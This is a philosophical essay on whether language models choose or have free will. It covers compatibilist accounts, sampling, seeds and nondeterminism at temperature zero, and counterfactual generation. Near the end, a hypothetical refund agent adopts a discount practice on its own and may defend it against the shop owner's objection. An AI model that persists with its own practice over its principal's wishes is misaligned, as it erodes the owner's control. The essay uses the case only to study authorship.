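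Even if all five steps are right, they show that models are not responsible, not that they can't choose. A cat that walks past its cushion to lie on a warm windowsill seems to choose the windowsill, but nobody holds the cat responsible for it. To show that models don't choose, Keshet would have to rely on intrinsic intentionality alone. If nothing means anything to a system, it is hard to see how it could prefer one option to another.

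The argument from grounding is the easiest part to test. A refund agent may receive a photograph of the crushed box as well as the customer's description. Keshet replies that models which take in images or sound still rely mostly on text and often report things that are not there. This finding is about particular systems, and it might not hold for a better one. Searle's argument would apply however well a system used images or sound.

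### Whether "as if" is enough

Keshet answers four objections. One comes from Daniel Dennett, who held that if we can reliably predict what something does by treating it as having beliefs and desires, then it has them in the only sense that matters. He called this approach the intentional stance. Keshet replies that the stance is a method of prediction, and that treating a system as if it had beliefs does not make them meaningful to the system.

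Dennett would not have accepted the distinction behind this reply. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to protect their frozen body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make plans that its builder could not foresee, but its goals are derived from the builder's. Dennett argued that natural selection built us as survival machines for our genes, so our own intentionality is derived too. Most people will find it obvious that their thoughts mean something to them, wherever their brains came from. Keshet can appeal to that, but would still have to explain what people have that models lack. Keshet leaves open what intentionality consists of, so the reply doesn't settle the disagreement with Dennett.

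Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury normally causes and that makes us wince and avoid the cause. If a computer has states in the right roles, it has the mental states. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. Functionalists can agree, since their view concerns the states between input and output. Most would deny that a gigantic table with a stored answer to every possible complaint thinks, even if it behaved just like a good clerk, because nothing inside it is organised in the right way. To convince functionalists that a network lacks mental states, Keshet would have to show that its internal states play the wrong roles.

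### Whether a statistical system can respond to reasons

A compatibilist may object that responding to reasons is enough for a model to choose. Keshet accepts this standard but holds that models do not meet even that, because statistical correlations govern their behaviour.

A system can be both statistical and responsive to reasons. "Statistical" describes how a network acquired its weights and what kind of output it computes, while "responsive to reasons" describes how behaviour changes when the reasons change. A doctor's judgement, for example, can be statistical in origin and still respond to evidence. After seeing ten thousand rashes, she may recognise measles through associations she could never spell out, and still revise her diagnosis when the blood test comes back negative.

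Some correlations do rule out responsiveness to reasons. If the refund agent pays whenever a complaint is in capital letters, it is responding to something that isn't a reason for a refund. We could test for this by varying the capitals and the damage separately. If whether it paid depended on the damage despite changes in wording, language and tone, calling the agent merely statistical would tell us little about whether it responds to reasons.

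Keshet can still object that responding to a reason falls short of recognising it as a reason, since even a thermostat responds to the cold. Fischer and Ravizza's account requires more than a thermostat can do. The process behind an action must be receptive to reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and must lead to a different action in response to at least some of them. Someone who would give up a concert if the ticket cost £1,000, but not if it cost £2,000, responds to price but not in an understandable pattern. Language models can meet these requirements to some degree, and researchers can measure how far they do.

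Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, ran a rough test on two OpenAI models and two from Anthropic, with the temperature set to zero to keep chance out. Each model had to decide whether a self-driving car should kill two pedestrians or go over a cliff with its one passenger, after giving both outcomes a value between −100 and +100. All four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter made the passenger the model's mother, all four killed the pedestrians. Porter then added pedestrians until each model sacrificed the mother, which took 3 pedestrians for o1-preview, 5 for Claude Opus, 8 for ChatGPT-4 and 20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When friends were watching and pleading, the numbers rose to 5, 30, 10 and 500, in the same order.

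Porter concludes that the models show the main features of compatibilist free will. Their decisions did change sensibly with the considerations, and as more pedestrians were put at risk, they eventually outweighed one mother. But a language model has no mother, so at best the models worked out what would count as a reason for somebody else. Some of the values also look odd. O1-preview gave one outcome −175 on a scale that stopped at −100, and ChatGPT-4 once rated both outcomes −100 and took one anyway, which would be picking by Ullmann-Margalit's definition. The values may have had little to do with how the models decided. The temperature is also in doubt, because OpenAI fixed it at 1 for o1-preview at release. Porter grants that a few dilemmas and four models are limited evidence.

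When Porter asked the four models to review their decisions, all found inconsistencies, three disagreed with some of their decisions and two proposed changes to their principles. A model can evidently reconcile conflicting answers when given both. This weakens Keshet's reply to the objection that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments, which is that a model may write in one context that people ought to keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. Keshet could more usefully ask whether a model acts differently after reconciling its answers. We expect a friend who says she was wrong about promises to behave differently next week. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so its next conversation starts from the same place unless the developer has given it a memory. Experiments are needed to determine whether models treat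 their answers as their own even within one conversation.

### Owning an action without alternatives

Someone might grant that the greedy refund agent responds to reasons but deny that it chooses, because it could not have done anything else.

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt argued against the underlying assumption that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers to keep his intentions hidden. He waits until Jones is about to decide, and will make him do it only if Jones is going to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would be if Black had not been there.

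Critics ask how Black knows what Jones will decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, an incompatibilist will say that Jones was never free, but if the sign is unreliable, Jones can still decide otherwise. Philosophers have since built better versions of the case. Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, calls the approach that grew out of these cases causal history compatibilism, because it looks at how an action came about and ignores what else might have happened.

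A shop could give its refund agent a simple version of Black, the standby intervener in Frankfurt's example, by adding a guard program that changes any other step to "refund" before it takes effect. Unlike Black, the guard intervenes only after the agent has produced the wrong token, but it still ensures that the customer gets the money. When the agent produces "refund" by itself, the guard does nothing, and if Frankfurt is right, the refund is as much the agent's own as it would be without the guard. What matters is how the agent arrived at it. Greedy decoding gets there through the message and the scores, while sampling at temperature 1 also depends on a random number below 0.53. Anyone who doesn't think choice requires alternatives therefore has no reason to want the random draw, and some reason to prefer doing without it.

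Fischer and Ravizza built their theory on cases of this kind. In one, Sally is learning to drive in a car with dual controls and turns right. Her instructor would have forced the car to the right if she had tried to go anywhere else, but he does not need to. Sally guides the car even though she could not have made it go another way. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control and think it is enough for responsibility. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons and be the agent's own. People make it their own, usually while growing up, by coming to see themselves, on good evidence, as the source of what they do and as fair targets of praise and blame.

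This last requirement looks a lot like Keshet's self-attributed action. So a model's lack of alternatives need not count against it, and its responsiveness may count in its favour. But Fischer and Ravizza would still want to know whether the model sees itself as an agent or has only learned to say so.

### List's three conditions

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sides with those who think free will requires alternatives. On his reading, Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List argues that anything with free will must meet three conditions. It must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities. It must also have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. A burglar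 who breaks a window in a planned break-in has this control, but a sleepwalker who breaks one does not.

List would judge whether an AI system meets these conditions by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as meeting them. His first draft required the agential view to be indispensable, but his final version, of August 2025, requires only good reasons. In every version, he rejects two other tests, whether the algorithm is indeterministic and whether anyone can predict the system. Because his friends know he prefers non-alcoholic drinks, they can predict that he will order one, but he still makes the choice.

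List and Keshet disagree directly over the agency condition. Keshet points out that training rewards a network for predicting text, not for truth or understanding. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that beliefs may arise as a by-product, since an accurate picture of the world helps predict what people write about it. He cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual neurons in language models that reliably encode places and dates. This is evidence that the models have representations, but it doesn't show that the representations mean anything to them. List doesn't require that, since he thinks free will is possible without consciousness.

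List explains causal control with two conditionals. In his example, his intention to vote yes in a committee causes his arm to go up because the arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would go up again with the same intention in similar circumstances. If we treat the refund agent's ranking of the four steps as its preference, both conditionals hold under greedy decoding, since the agent issues a refund whenever "refund" ranks first and otherwise does not. At temperature 1 the second conditional fails, because the same ranking leads to a refund only 53% of the time. If we describe the action more loosely, as doing something other than turning the customer away, the same scores produce it 97% of the time. List does not discuss sampling, but his account suggests that it may take away the agent's control over the particular step while leaving it in control of roughly what it does.

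### Possibilities at different levels

List argues that what is possible for a system depends on the level at which we describe it, so a greedy agent that can seem to have no alternatives does not necessarily fail his second condition. We can describe a person physically, as particles, or psychologically, by what she believes and wants. Many different arrangements of particles can realise the same beliefs and wants, and they may lead to different actions. The psychological description therefore leaves several actions open, even if someone who knows the exact arrangement may be able to deduce a single outcome. List thinks that "she could have done otherwise" is a psychological claim, so only the psychological description determines whether it is true.

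The same reasoning applies to a greedy model. Suppose ten customers report a broken vase, each in their own words. The exact tokens of each message determine the agent's next step, and eight messages lead to a refund and two to an escalation. If we describe the agent only as knowing that the vase is broken and wanting to keep the customer, it is in the same state all ten times, and that state is compatible with either step. The agent therefore has alternatives in List's sense without any random draw. A sampler adds one more low-level detail that the description leaves out, whether the random number comes from a quantum device or from a seed.

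Wright accepts that a system can be open at one level and fixed at another, but doubts that this is the openness people worry about. He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. If an atom gets through, a red light comes on, and if it hits the surface, a green one does. From outside, either light can come on. Then somebody installs a detector that measures each atom just after its release. If the detector shows that an atom will get through, Wright thinks it would be very strange to go on saying that the green light could come on this time.

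An engineer who knows the seed is like someone with that detector. She can compute that the next number is 0.60 and that this case will go to a human. List could rightly reply that a random number has no place in explaining why the agent handles complaints as it does. But we seem to have no reason to ignore what the engineer knows when we ask whether this customer could have been paid at once. List's notion of possibility is better suited to explaining a pattern of behaviour than to deciding what was possible on one occasion.

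### The chess computer and the Minecraft player

List himself raises an objection. A simple chess computer considers every legal move and takes the one that scores best, which sounds like an agent choosing among alternatives, yet few people would credit it with free will. He answers that we can describe the computer equally well, and arguably more simply, as a device that turns each board position into a specific next one, so we don't need to see it as an agent. If a system were too complex to explain this way in practice, it would be better to see it as an agent.

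This draws the line in an awkward place. A grandmaster facing a strong chess program anticipates its moves by asking what it is threatening, because nobody can trace its calculations at the board. If practical difficulty is the test, strong chess programs seem to qualify and weak ones do not. The answer would also depend on our tools. If researchers found a workable mechanical explanation of a language model next year, it would be odd to say that the model had lost its free will. List can avoid this by treating a successful explanation as evidence of agency rather than its definition, just as successful physics is evidence for gravity. But then some fact about the system must make the explanation true, and critics like Keshet will ask what that fact is.

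In 2025 Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher in Finland, applied List's conditions to two agents built around language models, an imaginary assassin drone called Spitenik and a real agent called Voyager that plays the computer game Minecraft. Voyager sets itself tasks such as making a pickaxe, writes programs to carry them out and keeps the ones that work. Martela writes in the abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, that the only viable way to explain either agent is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will. He does not claim that the agents are conscious, or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

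Voyager, an agent built by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues in 2023, runs almost without chance. They set the temperature to 0 everywhere except in the part that proposes new tasks, where they used 0.1 for variety. If Voyager chooses, random sampling can contribute very little to its choices. The small amount of chance also enters early, when the agent is collecting options, as in Dennett's two-stage model.

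### Luck at the level of the agent

List's account faces the luck objection again. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List’s Theory on Free Will*, points out that if a choice is still open after we have counted all of a person's reasons, she may do something she has good reason not to do. Determinism in particle physics would not prevent this. List and Wlodek Rabinowicz had answered this kind of worry by requiring that a free action be one the agent endorses, even though she could have acted otherwise. Kokko asks whether she might then fail to do what she endorses. If so, Luther would have to say he was lucky not to recant. If not, her endorsement determines what she does, and the choice was not open.

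Kokko prefers the second answer. He proposes that the agent's options should be open but that her reasons should determine which one she takes. He notes that economists model choice this way, with a set of available options and a rule that selects from it. In his example, a kleptomaniac named Alice lacks freedom because she steals no matter what reasons she has not to. A person whose reasons determine what she does has all the control she could want.

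Carried over to language models, Kokko's proposal favours greedy decoding. The network gives every step some probability, so none is closed off in advance, and the decoder then takes the one with the highest score. Sampling lets a worse step through. Kokko allows that a one-in-a-million chance of this would hardly matter. For two options whose scores differ by $d$, the chance of drawing the worse one is

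$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{d/T}}$$

and at temperature 1 it falls to one in a million only when $d$ is about 14. "Refund" and "escalate" are half a point apart, so between those two the worse one wins 38 times in a hundred.

That is a real loss, but a good deal of responsiveness remains. An intact parcel might reverse the scores, giving 2.0 to "refuse", 1.5 to "ask", 0.5 to "escalate" and −1 to "refund". If only the parcel changes and the random number stays the same, then at temperature 1 the agent refunds in both cases when the number is below about 0.03 and refuses in both when it is above about 0.97. For the remaining 95 per cent or so, it treats the two parcels differently. At 0.60, for example, it escalates the damaged parcel and refuses the intact one. A sampled agent can therefore respond to reasons quite well, despite the random draw.

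### From free will to responsibility

Wright also objects that List derives free will from theories that explain behaviour, while people who worry about free will usually want to know whether blame is justified. An anthropologist can explain an ancient sacrifice very well by what the worshippers believed about their gods, even though those gods did not exist. Similarly, an economist may need to assume that people choose among options, but this does not show that they have the control that would make it fair to punish them.

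List treats free will as necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, since a responsible agent also needs a capacity for moral thought, which animals arguably lack. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* argues that his conditions describe only functional autonomy, the ability to pursue given goals without supervision. It holds that strong free will would require a system to revise its ultimate goals in light of its values, which would require consciousness and feelings such as guilt. If weaker conditions were enough, the paper argues, developers could blame the system for harm they caused. List's theory gives them no such excuse, because he does not infer responsibility from free will. The worry is still reasonable, because *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an Aalto University press release on Martela's study, suggests that moral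 responsibility may move from the developer to the agent, though Martela also calls free will insufficient for it.

### What each position implies

None of these positions implies that the random draw is a choice. Several of the writers never discuss sampling, so the middle column shows what follows from their accounts.

| Position | The random draw | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Keshet | It adds variation but no authorship. | It is not a responsible agent, and greedy decoding would not change that. |
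| Frankfurt, Fischer and Ravizza | An agent can do without the alternatives it provides. | Its actions could be its own if they came from a process that responds to reasons and that it had made its own. |
| Porter | Free will does not need it. | It has a limited form of free will, shown by how its decisions change with the reasons. |
| List | It is not needed for alternatives, and it can weaken control over a particular step. | It has free will if we explain it best as an agent that chooses. Responsibility takes more. |
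| Martela | It plays no part in the argument. | Agents such as Voyager have functional free will. |
| Kokko | Any effect it has on the final selection makes the agent less responsive to reasons. | A model could choose freely if its own reasons settled which of the open options it took. |
| Wright | Ignoring the number that settles the outcome does not make the outcome open. | Explaining it as an agent would not justify blaming it. |
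| *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* | It cannot supply the values or feelings that a model lacks. | It has functional autonomy at most, and people remain responsible for what it does. |

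## Analysis of the sampler: seeds, numerical noise and replays

By "chance", philosophers usually mean events that nothing earlier determined. The random numbers used to sample a language model's output are rarely chance events in this sense, because anyone who knows the seed can calculate them.

### What a seed fixes

Starting from the seed, the generator repeats the same arithmetic. A toy version, far too simple for real use, multiplies the current number by 21, adds 7 and keeps the last two digits:

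$$x_{n+1} = (21x_n + 7) \bmod 100$$

Dividing each result by 100 gives the next draw. The first four draws from seed 93 are always 0.60, 0.67, 0.14 and 0.01. The sequence looks haphazard, and it runs through all hundred values before repeating, so each value comes up equally often. The refund agent's first draw with seed 93 is 0.60, which sends the case to a human, while seed 95 gives 0.02 and the customer gets the refund.

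Hydari and Iqbal put the point in a pair of formulas. While the state of the generator is unknown, we can only describe the output as a sample:

$$Y \sim D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big)$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $P_\theta$ stands for the network's probabilities in that state, $D_\lambda$ is the decoding procedure with its settings, and $Y$ is the text that comes out. Once we also know the state $R$ of the generator, the output is a function of its inputs:

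$$Y = D_\lambda\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid S), R\big)$$

This holds only if the weights, context, settings and numerical environment stay the same and the generator is at the same point in its sequence. If a program resumes a reply at its fiftieth token and restarts the generator from the original seed, it will use the first draw where the fiftieth belongs. A seed also controls nothing outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that it can't keep a web page or a database row from changing between runs.

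With its seed fixed, the refund agent at temperature 1 is as determined as the greedy version, so an incompatibilist who denies that the greedy agent chooses should say the same of the sampled one. The seed may come from something less predictable, such as electrical noise in the machine. But then the undetermined event happens once, possibly before the customer has written anything, so it is hard to see how it could be a decision about the customer's parcel.

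### Why temperature zero still varies

Greedy decoding uses no random numbers, but identical requests still often get different answers, partly because of rounding.

Computers store only a limited number of digits. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. The total of several numbers can therefore depend on the order in which they are added. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, demonstrates this with eight numbers. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals. A network's scores come from enormous numbers of such additions.

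Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab attribute the varying order to batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and it divides up the sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. So a customer who sends the same complaint twice may get slightly different scores because more people were using the service the second time. The server would repeat its results if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no single user controls that. Many engineers instead blame parallel processing, in which thousands of processor cores work at once and the chip combines their results as they finish. The researchers found that this is mostly not what happens. When they repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, every result matched to the last bit.

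To see how much this matters, the researchers asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten calculations took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

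Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the probabilities themselves, running four models 50 times in each set-up on four kinds of chip. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, about 90 per cent of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1 per cent varied by as much as 5 points. The variation grew with batch size but hardly depended on the model. It was largest for probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9, which follows from softmax. With two candidate tokens, a small change $\delta$ in the gap between their scores changes the probability $p$ of either by about

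$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

which is a quarter of $\delta$ when $p$ is 0.5 and only a hundredth of it when $p$ is 0.99.

Under greedy decoding, rounding matters mainly when the top two options are almost equal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny rounding error reverses their order, and the rest of the recipe may change with it. The refund agent's top two scores are half a point apart, so rounding probably won't change its choice. If they were almost equal, the number of other people using the server could affect the rounding and determine whether the customer got the refund.

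The differences matter more often in some tasks than in others. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeated runs at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs about 24 per cent of the time for GPT-4o mini and 9 per cent for a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new output. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 versions of a program per experiment at temperature 0. All were correct and differed only in details such as variable names and comments. But Joshi and colleagues cite work by Berk Atil and others in which accuracy on the same test varied by more than ten per cent between such runs.

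### Swapping the source of the draw

Since the sampler needs only a number between 0 and 1, many things can supply it. The shop's server could compute it from a seed, or a quantum device could produce it by measuring photons. A watermarking key could supply it too. In a scheme that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in 2022, while working at OpenAI, a secret key and the last few tokens together determine the numbers that the sampler uses. Readers without the key see ordinary text. Someone who has it can recompute the numbers and check whether the words fit them too well for coincidence. Averaged over possible keys, every token keeps the probability that the network gave it. (Some other watermarks use the key to favour certain tokens, which changes the probabilities slightly.)

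Suppose the shop replaces its seeded generator with a quantum device. The shares of refunds and escalations stay the same, but different customers get them. If the two sources are unconnected, the chance that both would give a particular customer the same step is

$$0.53^2 + 0.32^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 0.40$$

so about six customers in ten would have got something different.

Reversing the order of the options has an even larger effect. For example, a draw of 0.60 then produces "refund" instead of "escalate". Only draws between about 0.47 and 0.53 produce the same step in both orders, so reversing the list would change the outcome for about 94% of customers without changing the shop's monthly totals.

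The draw often determines what happens to the customer, but it doesn't express anything about the agent in the way a person's decision can express their generosity or caution. If it did, changing the device or the order would change what the agent expresses. But the probabilities stay the same after such a change, so the agent leans towards refunds as strongly as before and responds to damaged parcels in the same way.

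We can count the sampler as part of the agent, so that changing it produces a different agent, but then reordering a list of tokens replaces one agent with another that has all the same tendencies. That seems a serious drawback.

A more serious worry is that the argument also applies to humans, whose brains are noisy too. If surgeons could replace the noise in Kane's businesswoman with artificial noise of the same kind, her tendencies would presumably survive, and we might have to conclude that her decision in the alley did not express her either. Some critics of libertarianism would readily accept that. Kane would deny that the surgeons could do it, because he thinks the indeterminacy is a property of her effort and not something separate from it. Whoever is right about her, Kane's reply does not work for a sampler, because engineers routinely swap random number generators.

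Unlike a seed, a quantum device would produce an outcome that nothing fixed in advance, which incompatibilists think free choice requires. But that wouldn't make the outcome any more the agent's. A draw does sometimes express someone's purpose, though it may not be the agent's. If an employee tries seed after seed until the agent pays a friend's claim, the random number serves the employee's purpose.

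### Asking what the model would have said

After a case has gone to a human, the customer might ask whether it would have gone there if the parcel had been intact. Rerunning the agent on an edited complaint changes both the message and the random number. To isolate the effect of the message, we have to reuse the original randomness, which requires knowing exactly how the sampler uses it.

Two research groups independently proposed a method based on the Gumbel-max trick. The program adds a separate random number $g_i$ to each token's score and takes the highest total:

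$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$$

where each $u_i$ is an ordinary random number between 0 and 1. The odd-looking formula turns these into numbers with a Gumbel distribution, and with that distribution each token wins exactly as often as softmax requires. Aaronson's watermark is equivalent to this, with the key supplying the $u_i$.

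Take the refund agent at temperature 1 with one set of noise values. For the intact parcel, use the reversed scores from before, 2.0 for "refuse", 1.5 for "ask", 0.5 for "escalate" and −1 for "refund":

| Next step | Noise | Total, damaged parcel | Total, intact parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.1 | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| escalate | 0.9 | **2.4** | 1.4 |
| ask | 0.4 | 0.9 | **1.9** |
| refuse | −0.3 | −1.3 | 1.7 |

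The agent escalated the damaged parcel, and with the same noise it would have asked for more information about an intact one.

This makes sampling look less like a lottery. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) justifies the method partly by its resemblance to a model of human judgement that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, in which each option's apparent value fluctuates and a person takes whichever seems best at that moment. Someone could say that the refund agent likewise took what seemed best to it just then. But the two sampling methods give the same probabilities, and neither lets the complaint influence the noise, so switching from one to the other can hardly turn a lottery into a preference.

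In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the random number generator's state at every step so that they can replay the noise later. They had a small Llama model write a story about Captain Lyra, who reaches a treasure island and ends up with nothing. They then changed her name to Maeve in the existing story and had the model regenerate what followed. With fresh noise, the new version diverged from the original within a few words. With the original noise, the next sentence was identical and the one after it began the same way. The story then diverged, and Maeve wished for her lost love, who came back to her. Since the noise was identical, the happy ending must come from the new name's effect on the network's probabilities. Across 2,000 prompts and two models, Chatzi and colleagues found that replies generated with the original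 noise stayed closer to the original replies than those generated with new noise.

Van Inwagen's thought experiment replays a decision with the same agent and lets chance vary, whereas counterfactual generation keeps the sampling noise fixed and changes the input, so it can show what the network contributes. Chatzi and colleagues used it to look for bias in fictional census records. When they changed a person's sex from male to female in a record and replayed the noise, the income the model assigned usually stayed the same or fell.

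Ravfogel and colleagues can replay existing text without a record of its noise. They infer noise values that would have produced the observed tokens, then run an altered model with those values. In one test, they edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and replayed 75 sentences in which the unedited model had placed it in Paris. About 55 per cent of the new sentences placed it in Rome and 45 per cent still placed it in Paris, and other details often changed too. The inferred noise is never unique, because many noise values could have produced the same words.

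### Whether such questions have an answer

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that answers of this kind depend on implementation details. Suppose a model takes its seed from the clock, we prompt it on a Tuesday, and we then want to know what it would most likely have said to a different prompt. If we take the sampler literally, the answer may change when we add "and if it had been Wednesday", even though our question wasn't about the day of the week.

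Beckers therefore proposes to read a sampled model as its designers intend it, as a system that really is random, whatever its generator does underneath. To find out what it might have said to another prompt $x^*$, we just run it on $x^*$:

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*) \quad \text{for } x^* \neq x$$

The left side is the probability that the model would have answered $y^*$, given that it actually answered $y$ to $x$. The right side doesn't contain $x$ or $y$, so the model's actual answer gives us no information about what it would have said. There is therefore no single answer that the model would have given for the intact parcel. It would have had a 53 per cent chance of refusing, 32 per cent of asking a question, 12 per cent of escalating and 3 per cent of giving a refund.

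The Gumbel method, by contrast, favors the actual output. It guarantees that the output changes only if the new prompt raised the relative probability of a different one. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always raises the probability of the token the model actually produced. Suppose a model is equally likely to name any number from 1 to 1,000 under either of two prompts, and it names 1 under the first. Beckers points out that the guarantee then implies it would certainly have named 1 under the second. This helps when editing a story with as few changes as possible, but not when explaining an output, where we want to find small changes to the prompt that would have produced a different one. Beckers also shows that the Gumbel method adds further constraints that nobody has justified and that the guarantee does not require.

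The disagreement affects how we judge whether the refund agent responds to reasons. With the same random number, it treats a damaged and an intact parcel differently about 95 per cent of the time. But that figure assumes one particular sampler. Here is the same calculation for others, with the network's probabilities unchanged:

| How the program uses randomness | Cases in which the two parcels get different steps |
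|---|---|
| One number, in the order refund, escalate, ask, refuse | 95% |
| One number, in the order refund, refuse, escalate, ask | 71% |
| Gumbel-max with the same noise | 74% |
| A fresh draw for each parcel, as on Beckers's reading | 90% |

An engineer who moves "refuse" up the list does not make the agent less sensitive to damage. The change that matters is the drop in the probability of an immediate refund from 53 to 3 per cent. A measure of how a sampled model responds to reasons should use that change, not what would have happened to one customer with one random number.

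Calling a model nondeterministic in this way doesn't show that its alternatives are open in the libertarian sense. Like List's psychological level, this description omits some detail on purpose, in this case the seed. Sometimes people have good reason to include the seed. An engineer investigating one bad decision needs to know what the program did with that particular seed, even if the answer doesn't apply to any other program.

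### Unrepeatable noise as a basis for agency

In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025) suggest that numerical noise might be more than the nuisance described so far. They come from research on artificial life, which studies lifelike behaviour in software and machines. They start from the idea that an ordinary program is immortal. We can stop it, restart it and get the same run again, so nothing is ever at stake for it. A living thing has to keep itself going in circumstances that never quite repeat, and on the view they draw on, this is why things have meaning for it. They argue that meaning cannot make a difference in a fully determined system.

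Karelin and colleagues argue that large language models are no longer quite like ordinary programs. Rounding errors arise in parallel hardware, and the network can amplify them until two conversations diverge. Each run becomes unrepeatable and in that sense mortal. They suggest that this unrepeatability could be a basis for genuinely new behaviour and for AI that acts as an agent, and even that models may owe some of their surprising abilities to it.

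They say a system must make good use of noise, not just contain it. Under their proposed test, the system's behaviour should be unpredictable but still make sense in context, and the randomness must matter. If we can remove the randomness "without affecting the system's behaviors", it has no constructive role.

The evidence so far is discouraging by that standard. When Thinking Machines Lab removed the noise from runs of the Feynman prompt, the model still gave a full answer, the same one each time. In Claude Opus 4.6, the noise changed variable names and comments, but the programs all worked. These tasks are short, and Karelin and colleagues are concerned with behaviour that develops over a long time, so the question remains open. But the noise is also more repeatable than they suppose. If it comes mainly from batch sizes, as Thinking Machines Lab found, an operator who recorded every batch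 could replay the entire run.

Joshi and colleagues make a better case for variability. They argue that a single fixed output hides what a model can do, since methods that sample several lines of reasoning and compare them often find answers that greedy decoding misses. But they distinguish this deliberate sampling from numerical noise, and a seeded generator is enough to produce it. The benefit comes from having several different attempts, whether or not anyone could repeat them.

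Suppose the refund agent runs for a year and has a memory. One day a rounding error tips a near tie, and the agent offers a customer the damaged vase at half price. The customer is pleased. The agent records this, compares it with other cases, starts making the offer when the damage suits it, and drops it when a customer feels insulted. Months later the shop's owner complains about the lost income, and the agent either defends the practice or admits it was a mistake and stops. By then it would be natural to call the practice the agent's own. Karelin and colleagues would probably also want the agent to have something to lose, and they acknowledge that current models usually cannot modify themselves.

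The rounding error led to the first offer, but the agent's later judgements made the practice its own, and they could have done so if the first offer had come from a seed. A second copy of the agent, given the same customers and a recording of the same noise, would make the same offers and learn the same lessons. If only the original is an author, because its noise was live, then authorship depends on a difference that neither agent could detect and that affects nothing either of them does.

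## Experiments on when a model's answer is settled and whether the model treats it as its own

If the half-price offer became the refund agent's own practice, it was because of what the agent did after the rounding error. In real models, researchers can look for when an answer becomes settled. They can rerun a model from any point in its text, and read or change the numbers inside the network before it writes a word.

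### Rerunning an answer from each token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens that change how a text ends, which they call forking tokens. A story that starts "Billy woke up in a hotel" will probably go differently from one that starts "Billy woke up in a spaceship". Their method finds such tokens among those that a model is likely to produce:

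1. Generate one complete answer, for example by greedy decoding.
2. At each position in it, find every token that had a probability of at least 5 per cent.
3. Put each of these tokens after the text so far, and let the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. Count the final answers, giving each batch of 30 a weight equal to the probability of the token it started from.

Suppose the refund agent writes out some reasoning before it acts. It has written "The customer sent a", and the next word will be "photo" with a probability of 0.6 or "complaint" with a probability of 0.4. After "photo", 27 of the 30 continuations end in an immediate refund. After "complaint", only 9 do. Before the draw, the chance of an immediate refund is therefore

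$$0.6 \times \frac{27}{30} + 0.4 \times \frac{9}{30} = 0.66$$

The chance of a refund rises to 0.90 if the model draws "photo" and falls to 0.30 if it draws "complaint", so this draw is a fork. The next draw might be between "showing" and "of". If 27 of 30 continuations end in a refund after either word, that draw affects only the wording.

Bigelow and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to look for sudden changes in the mix of final answers across continuations, generating about a million tokens for each answer they studied. They found at least one such change in 63 per cent of cases where the model had to join the last letters of four names, in 43 per cent of exam questions and in 7 per cent of short stories. They found none in a simple task about coin flips. One question required identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the right answer, Robin Tunney, was the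 most frequent among the continuations. The model then named Mia Sara, who was born on the same date in a different year, and almost every continuation after that gave her as the answer.

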